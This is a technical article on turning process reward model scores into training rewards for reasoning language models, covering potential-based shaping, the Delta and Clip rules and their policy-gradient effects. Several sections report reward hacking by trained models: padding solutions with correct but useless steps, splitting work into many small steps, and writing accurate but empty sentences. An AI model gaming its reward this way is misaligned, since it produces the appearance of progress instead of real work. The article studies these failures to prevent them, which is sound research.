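# Differences between successive process reward model scores as rewards for training language models to reason

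## Step scores, returns and potential-based shaping

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's reasoning, whereas an outcome check grades only the final answer. Developers use PRM scores to pick the best of several finished solutions and as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Simply adding up the scores is a known hazard because a solution with more steps can collect more reward, so the model can learn to pad its solutions with steps that do not help to solve the problem. Several methods therefore reward the change in score from one step to the next. This form of reward comes from potential-based reward shaping, a technique for giving a learner extra rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

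### A solution as a path through text

Given a question s_0, the model writes K steps in sequence and then stops. The prefix s_k is the question plus the first k steps. Conventions for where a step ends vary. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines.

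Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out the usual way to describe text generation in terms of the states and actions used in reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or word fragment), which is appended to the text to form the new state. Grouping tokens into steps changes only the size of an action. The transition is deterministic because a given prefix plus a given step always makes the same longer prefix, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. A response also never passes through the same state twice, even if the model repeats itself, because each action makes the text longer.

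Because each prefix is a separate state, the number of states is enormous. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model must therefore score prefixes unlike any in its finite training set, and more of them as training changes the policy (the language model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next step).

### Outcome rewards and the policy gradient

The simplest reward is the outcome reward R, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward before the end. It takes little compute, but it is sparse. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks with n subproblems, each of which the model solves with probability p once it has solved any others that subproblem depends on. The paper proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2) on these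 tasks. With p = 0.5 and n = 20, roughly one attempt in a million succeeds, and the ratio falls to the order of one in a thousand. An attempt that solves nineteen subproblems and fails the last gets the same zero reward as an attempt that solves none.

The update itself is usually a policy gradient. For each response that the model samples, it adds up over the steps

(G_k − b(s_{k−1})) × ∇ log π(step k | s_{k−1}).

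Here π(step k | s_{k−1}) is the probability the model gave to step k, and moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that step more probable. The bracketed term is the weight on that direction, so the step becomes more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. G_k is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from step k to the end of the response. It excludes earlier rewards because step k could not have affected them.

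The other term, b, is the baseline, which reduces the noise of the update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a baseline leaves the update's expected direction unchanged if it depends only on what came before the step. The probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over those steps. Multiplying it by a number fixed before the model chose the step keeps the average at zero.

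Under an outcome reward alone, G_k equals R at every step. Every step of a correct response, even a wasted one, is therefore reinforced equally unless the baseline varies by prefix. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, uses the same baseline for every prefix and, as Fu and colleagues note, applies one weight to every token of a response. Working out which steps deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem. *InT* (2026) attributes the difficulty to length, since noise can overwhelm the learning signal over hundreds of steps.

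A better weight would be the advantage, which measures how much better a step is than the model's average step from the same prefix. Write V(s) for the expected return from prefix s. With an outcome reward, V(s) is the chance that the current model, continuing from s, reaches a correct answer. Because appending a step is deterministic, the advantage of step k is V(s_k) − V(s_{k−1}), with R in place of V(s_k) at the last step. According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. V is unknown, so training has to estimate it. A PRM might supply the estimate, depending on what its scores mean.

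### What a PRM score measures

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a network takes the question and the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The labels in the training data, which are of two main kinds, determine what that number means.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to label solution steps as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is still technically valid). Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Supervision stops at the first wrong step. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the team multiplied these probabilities to get the probability that the whole solution contains no mistake.

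Labels from sampled completions reflect a prefix's chance of leading to the right answer. To avoid the cost of human labelling, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had another model, the "completer", write N continuations from a given prefix, and then counted how many reached the known right answer. The soft label is the fraction that did. The hard label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise. The soft label is therefore a direct estimate of V for the completer, not for the model in training. The hard label is more lenient. With N = 8, as in *Math-Shepherd*, a prefix with a 25% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 about 90% of the time.

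Soft labels are also noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that the same procedure can give a different count on a second run. This noise matters when one score is subtracted from another. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pair of labels is therefore too noisy to reliably show that a step raised the chance of success by 0.1. A PRM's scores may be less noisy than this because the model smooths over many labels.

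Papers disagree on what "process reward model" means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves the term for models of step correctness and notes that other work uses it for value functions, which is how *InT* defines it.

The two kinds of label can disagree in both directions. A completer may be too weak to finish from a correct prefix, so *SCAN* (2025) treats a PRM with sampled labels as an estimate of the completer's abilities rather than of the step's correctness. A completer may also reach the right answer despite a mistake, and *GenPRM* (2025) reports many wrong steps from which some continuation still succeeded. The labels can also differ when a step only restates the question, since it contains no error but may leave the chance of success unchanged.

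Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, indicate how often this happens. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once using sampled completions and once using a large language model to judge each step. The two methods agreed on where the error lay in only about 40% of cases. The team then tested PRMs on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The PRM trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5, while the one trained on all 860,000 with sampled labels scored 40.1. The gap was widest for solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, where a PRM trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time and one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled labels found it 3.8% of the time. When the task was instead to choose the best of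 eight solutions, judged by final answer, the PRM trained on the team's own sampled labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on human labels, 65.9% to 64.9%. Both results are to be expected, because the two PRMs measure different things.

The meaning of a difference between scores depends on what the scores estimate. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, scores stay near 1 while the solution is sound, so the differences are close to zero except for a large drop at the first error. If each score is the probability of eventual success, the difference measures progress and approximates the advantage. For scoring whole solutions, Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score when a PRM has sampled labels, because each score already estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer. Products or minimums suit scores that estimate step correctness.

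### The shaping theorem

A problem similar to padding appeared in reinforcement learning long before language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use this case to introduce the remedy, which is to give each state a number and reward the agent for the change in that number. Moving away from the goal then loses as much reward as moving closer gains.

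The general result is due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that attaches a number to each state. To the task's own reward for moving from state s to state s', add

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. The set of optimal policies with the added reward is then the same as without it. This property is policy invariance. In the case of language models, the states are prefixes, Φ(s_k) is usually the PRM score of the prefix or its estimated chance of success, and γ is normally 1. The added reward for step k becomes the potential difference Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}).

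For γ = 1 the proof takes a few lines. Add up the potential differences over a response of K steps:

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_{K−1})] = Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0).

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. With the outcome reward included, the total for the response is R + Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is set to zero wherever a response ends, then Φ(s_K) = 0 and the total becomes R − Φ(s_0). Since Φ(s_0) depends only on the question, every response to that question loses the same amount. A policy with the highest expected reward therefore keeps it, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

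Φ does not have to be accurate. The best policies remain the best even if Φ assigns an arbitrary fixed number to every prefix. A good potential can speed up learning and a bad one can slow it down, but the theorem does not cover speed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasises in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A useless step can still earn a positive reward when the model writes it. The theorem guarantees only that later steps cancel the gain by the end of the response. The potential also has to stay fixed during training, and one that changes needs a separate argument.

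The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook, because a PRM also scores finished responses, and that score is rarely zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the requirement matters. Φ(s_0) is fixed before the model writes anything, but Φ(s_K) depends on what the model wrote, so leaving it in the total can change which response ranks highest. The paper's solution is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in, including when time runs out. For a language model, this applies to responses cut off at the token limit as well as those that end in an answer.

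The condition that the potential return to zero at the end matters more in text than in a maze. A walker in a maze can reach the same square by many routes, so the total reward collected so far does not depend on the square alone. A text prefix contains its whole history, so Φ(s_k) can be defined as the sum of all step rewards up to s_k. Any step reward, including plain PRM scores, is then a difference of potentials, but with plain scores the potential does not return to zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this difference form may produce worse policies unless one assumes more about the task. For text, requiring the form does not by itself exclude any step reward.

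### A three-step example

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20?" correctly 40% of the time, and Φ equals the true chance of success, so Φ(s_0) = 0.4. In both of the following responses, step 1 lists the multiples 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, which raises the chance to 0.7. Response A then rewrites the sum as 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), which raises the chance to 0.9, and finishes with the correct answer, 63. Response B makes an addition error in step 2, which lowers the chance to 0.2, and finishes with a wrong answer. Φ is zero at the end of both responses.

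| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: potential difference | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| A: outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A: combined reward | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| A: return-to-go | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| B: potential difference | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| B: outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: combined reward | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| B: return-to-go | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 | |

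The potential differences sum to −0.4, or −Φ(s_0), in both responses, so A's return is still exactly 1 higher than B's, as it would be under the outcome reward alone. The difference at A's last step is large and negative because the zero condition makes the potential fall from 0.9 to 0, but the outcome reward more than offsets this drop.

Each return-to-go in the table equals R − Φ(s_{k−1}), the outcome reward minus the potential of the prefix before the step, so the potential serves as a baseline. The return-to-go for step 1 is therefore 0.6 in one response and −0.4 in the other, although the step and its immediate reward are identical. Over many responses that begin with this step, 70% succeed and 30% fail, so the average return-to-go is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.3, which is both the advantage of step 1 and its potential difference.

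## How summed step scores pay for padding, and the Delta rule

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of preventing padding by rewarding differences between PRM scores, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They asked whether reward models that are good at picking the best of several finished solutions also help when their scores serve as training rewards. Using the sum of the scores as a reward ruined the model, because it learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. They then proposed two changes to the reward, Clip and Delta. Delta takes the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the sum telescopes and extra steps no longer raise it. But the training update depends on more than that sum, and it still reinforces some kinds of padding under Delta.

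### A training run that collapsed

The team made its most detailed comparison on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, using training questions from the MathInstruct collection of mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus the PRM's score for each step. The PRM was trained on hard labels of the kind *Math-Shepherd* introduced, based on eight continuations per prefix from a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

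The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the model can change in one update. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each prefix, and uses this prediction as the baseline. A separate penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour.

Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, under greedy decoding (always writing the most probable next token). Five passes through the training questions with only the reward for correct answers (the success reward) raised this to 30.58%. When the team added PRM scores to the reward, accuracy was 11.16% after one pass and fell further in later passes, while the number of steps per solution grew. One sampled solution received a total reward of 146.42. No step can score more than 1 and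 a correct answer adds only 5, so that solution must have had at least 142 steps.

Later experiments had similar problems. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models on PRM scores and found that using the usual sum of future rewards made training collapse almost immediately. In one of their examples, a solution starts with three steps of general thinking, which score well, followed by six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. Summing makes the thinking steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, and the model learned to think without solving the problem. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's process rewards kept rising after the thirtieth training update while its outcome rewards fell. The agent used up its allowed interactions in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when it was trained on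 outcomes alone.

Summed scores do not always cause a collapse. *Math-Shepherd* had already used PPO with a reward after every step, and raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward model that scored only whole solutions. The run with step rewards capped each sequence at 512 tokens and used a tenth of the learning rate that Gao and colleagues used for their 1.5B model. Both settings leave less room for padding to develop, which may explain why training did not collapse.

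### Why correct filler earns reward

Suppose a model adds twenty steps that restate what it has already established, and the PRM scores each at 0.9. With a weight of 1 on process rewards and 5 on success, the filler adds 20 × 0.9 = 18 to the return, while a correct answer adds 5. A padded wrong solution therefore earns 13 more than an otherwise similar correct one without the padding. Six filler steps are enough to outweigh a correct answer, since 6 × 0.9 = 5.4.

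Filler also raises the weight on earlier steps, because each step's return-to-go includes all later rewards. Twenty filler steps at the end add 18 to the weight on every step before them, regardless of that step's quality. The critic can learn to predict the higher return, but a solution with still more filler will then exceed that prediction. Cheng and colleagues also note that the possible range of the return grows with the number of steps, even though each reward stays within fixed limits.

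A PRM can reward this kind of padding without making a mistake, because a restatement of a known fact is a correct step and deserves a high score for correctness. Hard labels have the same effect. If the completer's chance of success is 35% both before and after a filler step, the step still gets a hard label of 1 about 97% of the time, and a PRM that predicted these labels perfectly would score it at 0.97. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can also exploit flaws that a PRM picks up from imperfect training data. That is a real danger, but a more accurate PRM would not solve the padding problem, because the fault lies in adding up the scores.

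*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a clear case of padding outside mathematics. Its PRM checks whether each sentence of a model's reasoning is faithful to a given text. The trained model began to write sentences that were accurate but added no information. The remedy was a separate penalty, based on comparing each new sentence with the most similar earlier one to judge whether it adds anything. Pan and colleagues list meaningless repetition and extraneous reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

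### Length penalties and averages

To study the problem without a full training run, Gao and colleagues took Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's solution to a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and padded it in three ways. They added empty phrases such as "Step done." to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the sentence giving the answer. They then compared the returns of such padded solutions under different reward formulas as the repetition grew.

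Two familiar corrections failed this test. One, length normalisation, divides each step's score by the number of steps, so the return becomes the average score. Filler then raises the return whenever it scores above the current average. If the model adds twenty steps scored at 0.9 to a four-step solution that averages 0.7, the average rises to about 0.87.

A length penalty subtracts an amount from the reward for each step. If that amount is constant, filler still raises the total reward whenever its score exceeds the penalty. A penalty above 0.9 would deter the filler in this example, but useful steps that scored below the penalty would also lower the total. Gao and colleagues describe their penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's position, so later steps lose more. With a penalty of 0.02 times the position, filler scored at 0.9 still raises the total up to the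 44th step. Under both corrections, some padded solutions still ranked above correct ones.

Averaging step scores can push a model towards too many steps or too few. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to combine step judgements with a verdict on the whole solution. In one, 40% of the reward was the fraction of steps that the PRM marked correct. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which raises the fraction, since one wrong step in four gives 75% but one in twenty gives 95%. In another, each step earned plus or minus 1 divided by the number of steps. The model put its entire solution into a single step, which could earn the full reward of 1.

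### The Clip and Delta rules

Clip sets a threshold, η, and replaces the score Φ(s_k) of each step with

min(Φ(s_k) − η, 0).

Under Clip, a step that scores at or above the threshold gets zero reward and a step below it gets a negative reward, so the process rewards can never sum to more than zero. Filler that scores at or above the threshold therefore doesn't change the return, and filler that scores below it lowers the return with each repetition. The model still has an incentive to leave out steps that the PRM is likely to score below the threshold, because this avoids negative rewards.

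Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution of K steps, the process reward is

- Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k+1}) for each step before the second-to-last,
- Φ(s_{K−1}) for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step.

Gao and colleagues drop the last step's score because the success reward already covers that step. If the scores in a five-step solution are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the process rewards are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. They sum to 0.8, the score of the first step. Inserting twenty filler steps scored 0.9 in the middle would raise a plain sum of the scores by 18, but under the Delta rule each added step gets a reward of zero and the total stays at 0.8.

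The paper's Theorem 1 gives the return-to-go. Let α be the weight on process rewards and R the outcome reward. From any step k before the last, the process rewards telescope:

[Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k+1})] + [Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_{k+2})] + … + Φ(s_{K−1}) = Φ(s_k).

The return-to-go is therefore R for the last step and αΦ(s_k) + R for every earlier step, which is Φ(s_k) + 5R with the weights used in training. The total for the whole solution (k = 1) is αΦ(s_1) + R, which has a fixed upper limit however many steps the model writes. Gao and colleagues say one advantage is that later process rewards no longer affect the weight on a step.

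The team also combines Clip and Delta by clipping each score and then taking differences of the clipped scores, so the return-to-go becomes α min(Φ(s_k) − η, 0) + R.

### Effects on accuracy

The team compared the rewards on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent, with greedy decoding and with random sampling. Rows from the third onwards add a learned reward to the success reward.

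| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| PRM scores, after pass 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Standardised PRM scores, after pass 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Standardised PRM scores, after pass 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

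The outcome reward model, a network that predicts whether a finished solution is correct, made almost no difference, presumably because the success reward already supplied that information. Standardising the PRM scores, rescaling them to a common mean and spread, only delayed the collapse. A filler step that scores above the mean still earns a positive reward each time the model writes it.

The clearest result in the table is that both Clip and Delta prevented the collapse. Their benefit over the success reward alone is much less certain. Under greedy decoding, Delta alone gained 0.10 percentage points, Clip alone lost 0.28, and the two together gained 0.86. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so an accuracy of about 30% has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points from the choice of problems alone, which is only a little smaller than the combined gain. The gains under sampling, of about 0.9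 to 1.4 points, are more encouraging.

For five other Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the team compared training with the success reward alone to training with Clip and Delta added. Adding them raised greedy accuracy on MATH for four models and lowered it for one, with changes between −0.42 and +0.68 points. Accuracy under sampling rose for all five, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The PRM contributed little to the largest improvement in the paper, from 52.76% to 81.22% under sampling for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. That model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, and training with the success reward alone raised its accuracy to 79.95%.

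These results support combining Clip and Delta as a safe way to add PRM scores and achieve small gains. They provide less evidence about Delta alone, which the team tested on only one model.

### What Delta rewards at each step

A limit on the total return does not by itself determine what the model learns, because the policy gradient weights each step by its own return-to-go. Under Delta that weight is αΦ(s_k) + R, so the process part is the step's own PRM score. Except for how the last step is treated, using plain PRM scores as rewards and discounting all later process rewards to zero would give the same weight. The process reward therefore depends on how well a step itself scores, not on how it affects the scores of later steps.

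Suppose the model has written one step, which the PRM scored at 0.9, and is equally likely to continue in either of two ways. It can restate a known equation, a safe step that the PRM scores at 0.97 and that leads to a correct answer 50% of the time. Or it can attempt a substitution that would simplify the problem. The PRM scores this step at 0.70 because the substitution is less certain to be valid, but it leads to a correct answer 54% of the time.

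| | Safe step | Useful step |
|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Expected success reward | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| Expected weight under Delta | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Expected total return | 3.40 | 3.60 |

The useful step leads to a higher total return, since both solutions begin with the same 0.9 and the useful one succeeds more often, but Delta gives the safe step the higher weight. On average, the update therefore makes the safe step more likely and lowers the total return, which Delta was designed to keep within bounds. The critic cannot correct this because it predicts the same value for both steps.

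The scores differ by 0.27 and a correct answer adds 5 to the reward, so Delta gives the safe step a higher expected reward unless the useful step raises the chance of success by more than 5.4 percentage points. In practice, the model may also learn from the score difference sooner than from the success reward, because the score difference is the same in every attempt and the success reward is far noisier. With a success chance near one half, the success reward has a standard deviation of about 2.5, while its expected value differs by only 0.2 between the two steps.

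Delta can similarly favour delaying the answer. The last step receives no process reward, but a filler step before it receives its own score. If the model is ready to answer and instead inserts a restatement that scores 0.97, the restatement has a weight of 0.97 + 5R, compared with 5R for answering immediately. Delta therefore favours the restatement unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than about 19 percentage points. This incentive is weaker than under plain summation, where an early filler step can be credited with the scores of all the filler that follows, but it recurs at each point where the model could finish.

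Clip removes much of both preferences. If the threshold is 0.70 or lower, the safe step and the useful step both have a clipped score of zero, so only their chances of success matter. A filler step that scores above the threshold adds no more reward than stopping. This could explain why Clip and Delta together had the best greedy accuracy, though the difference from Delta alone is small.

### Why the update does not follow the total return

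Policy-gradient methods normally drop past rewards from a step's weight, as in the return-to-go, without changing the expected update. Siboni (2026) explains in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* that this works if each past reward is fixed before the model chooses the current step. Such a reward contributes nothing to the update on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't.

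Delta breaks this condition because the reward recorded for step k−1, Φ(s_{k−1}) − Φ(s_k), depends on step k. The trainer still treats that reward as past and leaves it out when weighting step k. The rewards recorded before step k sum to Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_k). If the update kept them, they would cancel the Φ(s_k) in the return-to-go and leave Φ(s_1), which steps after the first cannot change.

The correct gradient of the expected total, αΦ(s_1) + R, can therefore give the first step a weight of αΦ(s_1) + R and every later step a weight of R. Delta instead adds αΦ(s_k) to the weight of each step from the second to the second-to-last, which produces the preference for safe steps in the example above. Even the correct gradient would not always preserve the best policies, because the first step's score remains in the total and a model could raise that score by opening with a safe restatement of the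 question.

Delta's update need not follow the gradient of some other sensible quantity. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) study updates that discount future rewards when weighting an action but give the same importance to actions early and late in an episode. With a discount factor of zero, each action's weight is its immediate reward, which is how Delta treats process scores. They prove that for any discount factor below 1, there are tasks where the update is not the gradient of any function.

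The counterexample has two decisions, each controlled by its own parameter. The agent reaches the second decision only if it makes the right choice at the first, and it receives a reward of 1 only if it also makes the right choice at the second. With a discount factor of zero, the first parameter never changes, because the first decision earns no immediate reward. The second parameter changes at a rate that depends on the first, since the agent must reach the second decision to learn from it. In a true gradient, the effect of the first parameter on the second's update must equal the effect of the second on the first's. Here the first effect is positive and the second is zero.

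Delta's update can also fail to be a gradient. Suppose the PRM scores the model's first step zero whatever the model writes. One choice of first step ends the solution, and the other leads to a second step that scores 1 or 0, followed by an answer. The process part of Delta's update then has the same form as the counterexample, so it is not a gradient. The success part is a gradient, but adding it to the process part cannot make the sum one. Training therefore does not steadily increase any single quantity, and the usual guarantees for gradient methods do not apply.

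An update of this kind can still work well, and Nota and Thomas caution that applying their result to a given algorithm requires attention to its other details. But they also construct an example, with a discount factor of zero and one parameter controlling the choice in every state, where exact updates drive the agent towards the worst possible total reward, −99, when 99 was achievable. Language models also share their parameters across states, but Delta does not discount the success reward, so a large enough weight on success can counteract the process scores. The weight of 5 may have helped keep Gao and colleagues' experiments stable.

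### The sign and timing of the difference

Delta and potential-based shaping both reward a step with the difference between two neighbouring scores. Potential-based shaping gives step k the reward Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}), the rise in score that the step produced, whereas Delta gives it Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k+1}), the fall in score at the following step.

The table compares the process rewards for a four-step solution whose PRM scores are 0.90, 0.97, 0.70 and 0.95. It assumes a potential of 0.50 for the question alone and, for potential-based shaping, a final potential of zero. All process rewards have a weight of 1, and the table omits the success reward.

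| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.52 |
| Return-to-go, plain scores | 3.52 | 2.62 | 1.65 | 0.95 | |
| Delta reward | −0.07 | +0.27 | +0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Return-to-go, Delta | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0 | |
| Potential difference | +0.40 | +0.07 | −0.27 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Return-to-go, potential difference | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.97 | −0.70 | |

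The score falls by 0.27 at step 3. Potential-based shaping gives step 3 a reward of −0.27, while Delta gives step 2 a reward of +0.27. Delta's return-to-go, the sum of rewards from a step onward, equals that step's own score, so Delta does not encourage steps that lead to worse ones, even though the individual rewards might suggest that it does.

Under potential-based shaping, the process part of the return-to-go is the baseline −Φ(s_{k−1}), which does not depend on the step chosen at s_{k−1}. The safe and useful steps in the earlier example would therefore have the same process contribution, and the useful one would have the higher expected return because it is more likely to lead to success. Bahrpeyma states the corresponding result for optimal behaviour, where shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking does not change. Delta adds αΦ(s_k),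 which depends on the step the model chooses and can change the ranking.

The trouble comes from the timing of Delta's rewards, not their reversed sign. The negative of a PRM score is also a valid potential, since the shaping theorem allows any function of the prefix. But Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k+1}) becomes known only when the model writes step k+1, and Delta credits it to step k. If the trainer moved each of Delta's rewards one step later, the process part of the return-to-go for step k would be αΦ(s_{k−1}) for every step after the first. That number is fixed before the model chooses step k, so it would act only as a baseline. After the first step, everything the PRM contributes to the expected direction of Delta's update therefore comes from crediting each difference one step early.

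## The difference as a reward and as an advantage

A trainer that avoids Delta's mistake and credits each difference to the step that caused it can use the difference in two ways. It can treat Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}) as a reward, so that the weight on step k is the sum of that difference and the differences of all later steps. The PRM's scores then don't affect the expected update. Alternatively, it can treat the difference as an estimate of step k's advantage and weight the step by that difference alone, in which case the scores and any errors in them affect the update.

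### Summing the differences

Set γ = 1 and let the potential be zero at the end of the response. The shaping rewards from step k onwards add up to

[Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1})] + [Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_{K−1})] = −Φ(s_{k−1}).

With the outcome reward included, the weight on step k is R − Φ(s_{k−1}). Since Φ(s_{k−1}) is a baseline, the expected update is the same as with the outcome reward alone, however poor the PRM is. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives the same derivation for single tokens, with a potential computed from a language model's own output probabilities.

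This result is stronger than policy invariance. The shaping theorem concerns only which policies are best, but here the PRM also leaves the expected direction of each update unchanged, whatever the starting policy. A PRM used this way cannot encourage padding, but it also cannot make the model prefer a sound derivation to a lucky guess, because any preference it adds to the outcome reward cancels out.

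### One advantage for the whole response

Plain GRPO doesn't give each step its own return-to-go. It samples a group of responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's total, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token. With potential differences added, response i has the total R_i − Φ(s_0). The group's average falls by the same Φ(s_0), so the subtraction removes it:

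[R_i − Φ(s_0)] − [R̄ − Φ(s_0)] = R_i − R̄.

The standard deviation doesn't change either. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct and Φ(s_0) = 0.5. The totals are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, with an average of −0.25, so the correct response is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The outcome rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have the same differences from their average. So the PRM doesn't even affect the noise, and the compute spent scoring the steps is wasted.

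The cancellation again depends on the zero potential at the end. If the trainer leaves the final score in, the reward also depends on how the PRM scores the finished response. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds a single difference to the reward for the whole response: the change in a probe's correctness between the model's initial reasoning and the end of its tool use. That change varies from one response to another, so the subtraction does not cancel it. *TACO* cites the shaping theorem for the form of this reward but explicitly claims no end-to-end guarantee.

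GRPO also has a variant for process rewards. As *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes it, the trainer normalises all the step rewards, then sums them over later steps. With potential differences as the step rewards, this brings back an incentive to write more steps. The differences in each response add up to −Φ(s_0), so their average is negative, and subtracting it raises the reward for every step. If Φ(s_0) = 0.5 and responses average ten steps, each remaining step adds 0.05 to the return-to-go before rescaling.

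### Weighting each step by its own difference

If the weight on step k is only Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}), with R − Φ(s_{K−1}) on the last step, then −Φ(s_{k−1}) is still a baseline. But the weight no longer includes the later differences that would have cancelled Φ(s_k), so on average the update favours whichever step leads to the highest-scoring prefix. Delta's process weight, αΦ(s_k), has the same expected effect apart from its scale. Both weights therefore favour safe steps over useful ones, and subtracting the previous score only makes the update less noisy.

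Even when the differences sum to a fixed total, weighting each token by its own difference can change what the model learns. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the example of a two-token response whose potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The differences are +1 and −1, which sum to zero. Weighting the whole response by that sum would have no effect, but weighting each token by its own difference makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

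If Φ equals V, the current policy's chance of success, the difference is the true advantage and the expected update again matches outcome-only training. Schulman and colleagues show that this one-step estimate is generally biased for any other value function. If Φ = V + e, where e is the error, the expected update differs from the correct one by the average of e(s_k) × ∇ log π. An error that is the same for all possible next steps averages out, as a baseline does, but one that is larger after some steps than after others makes those steps more likely.

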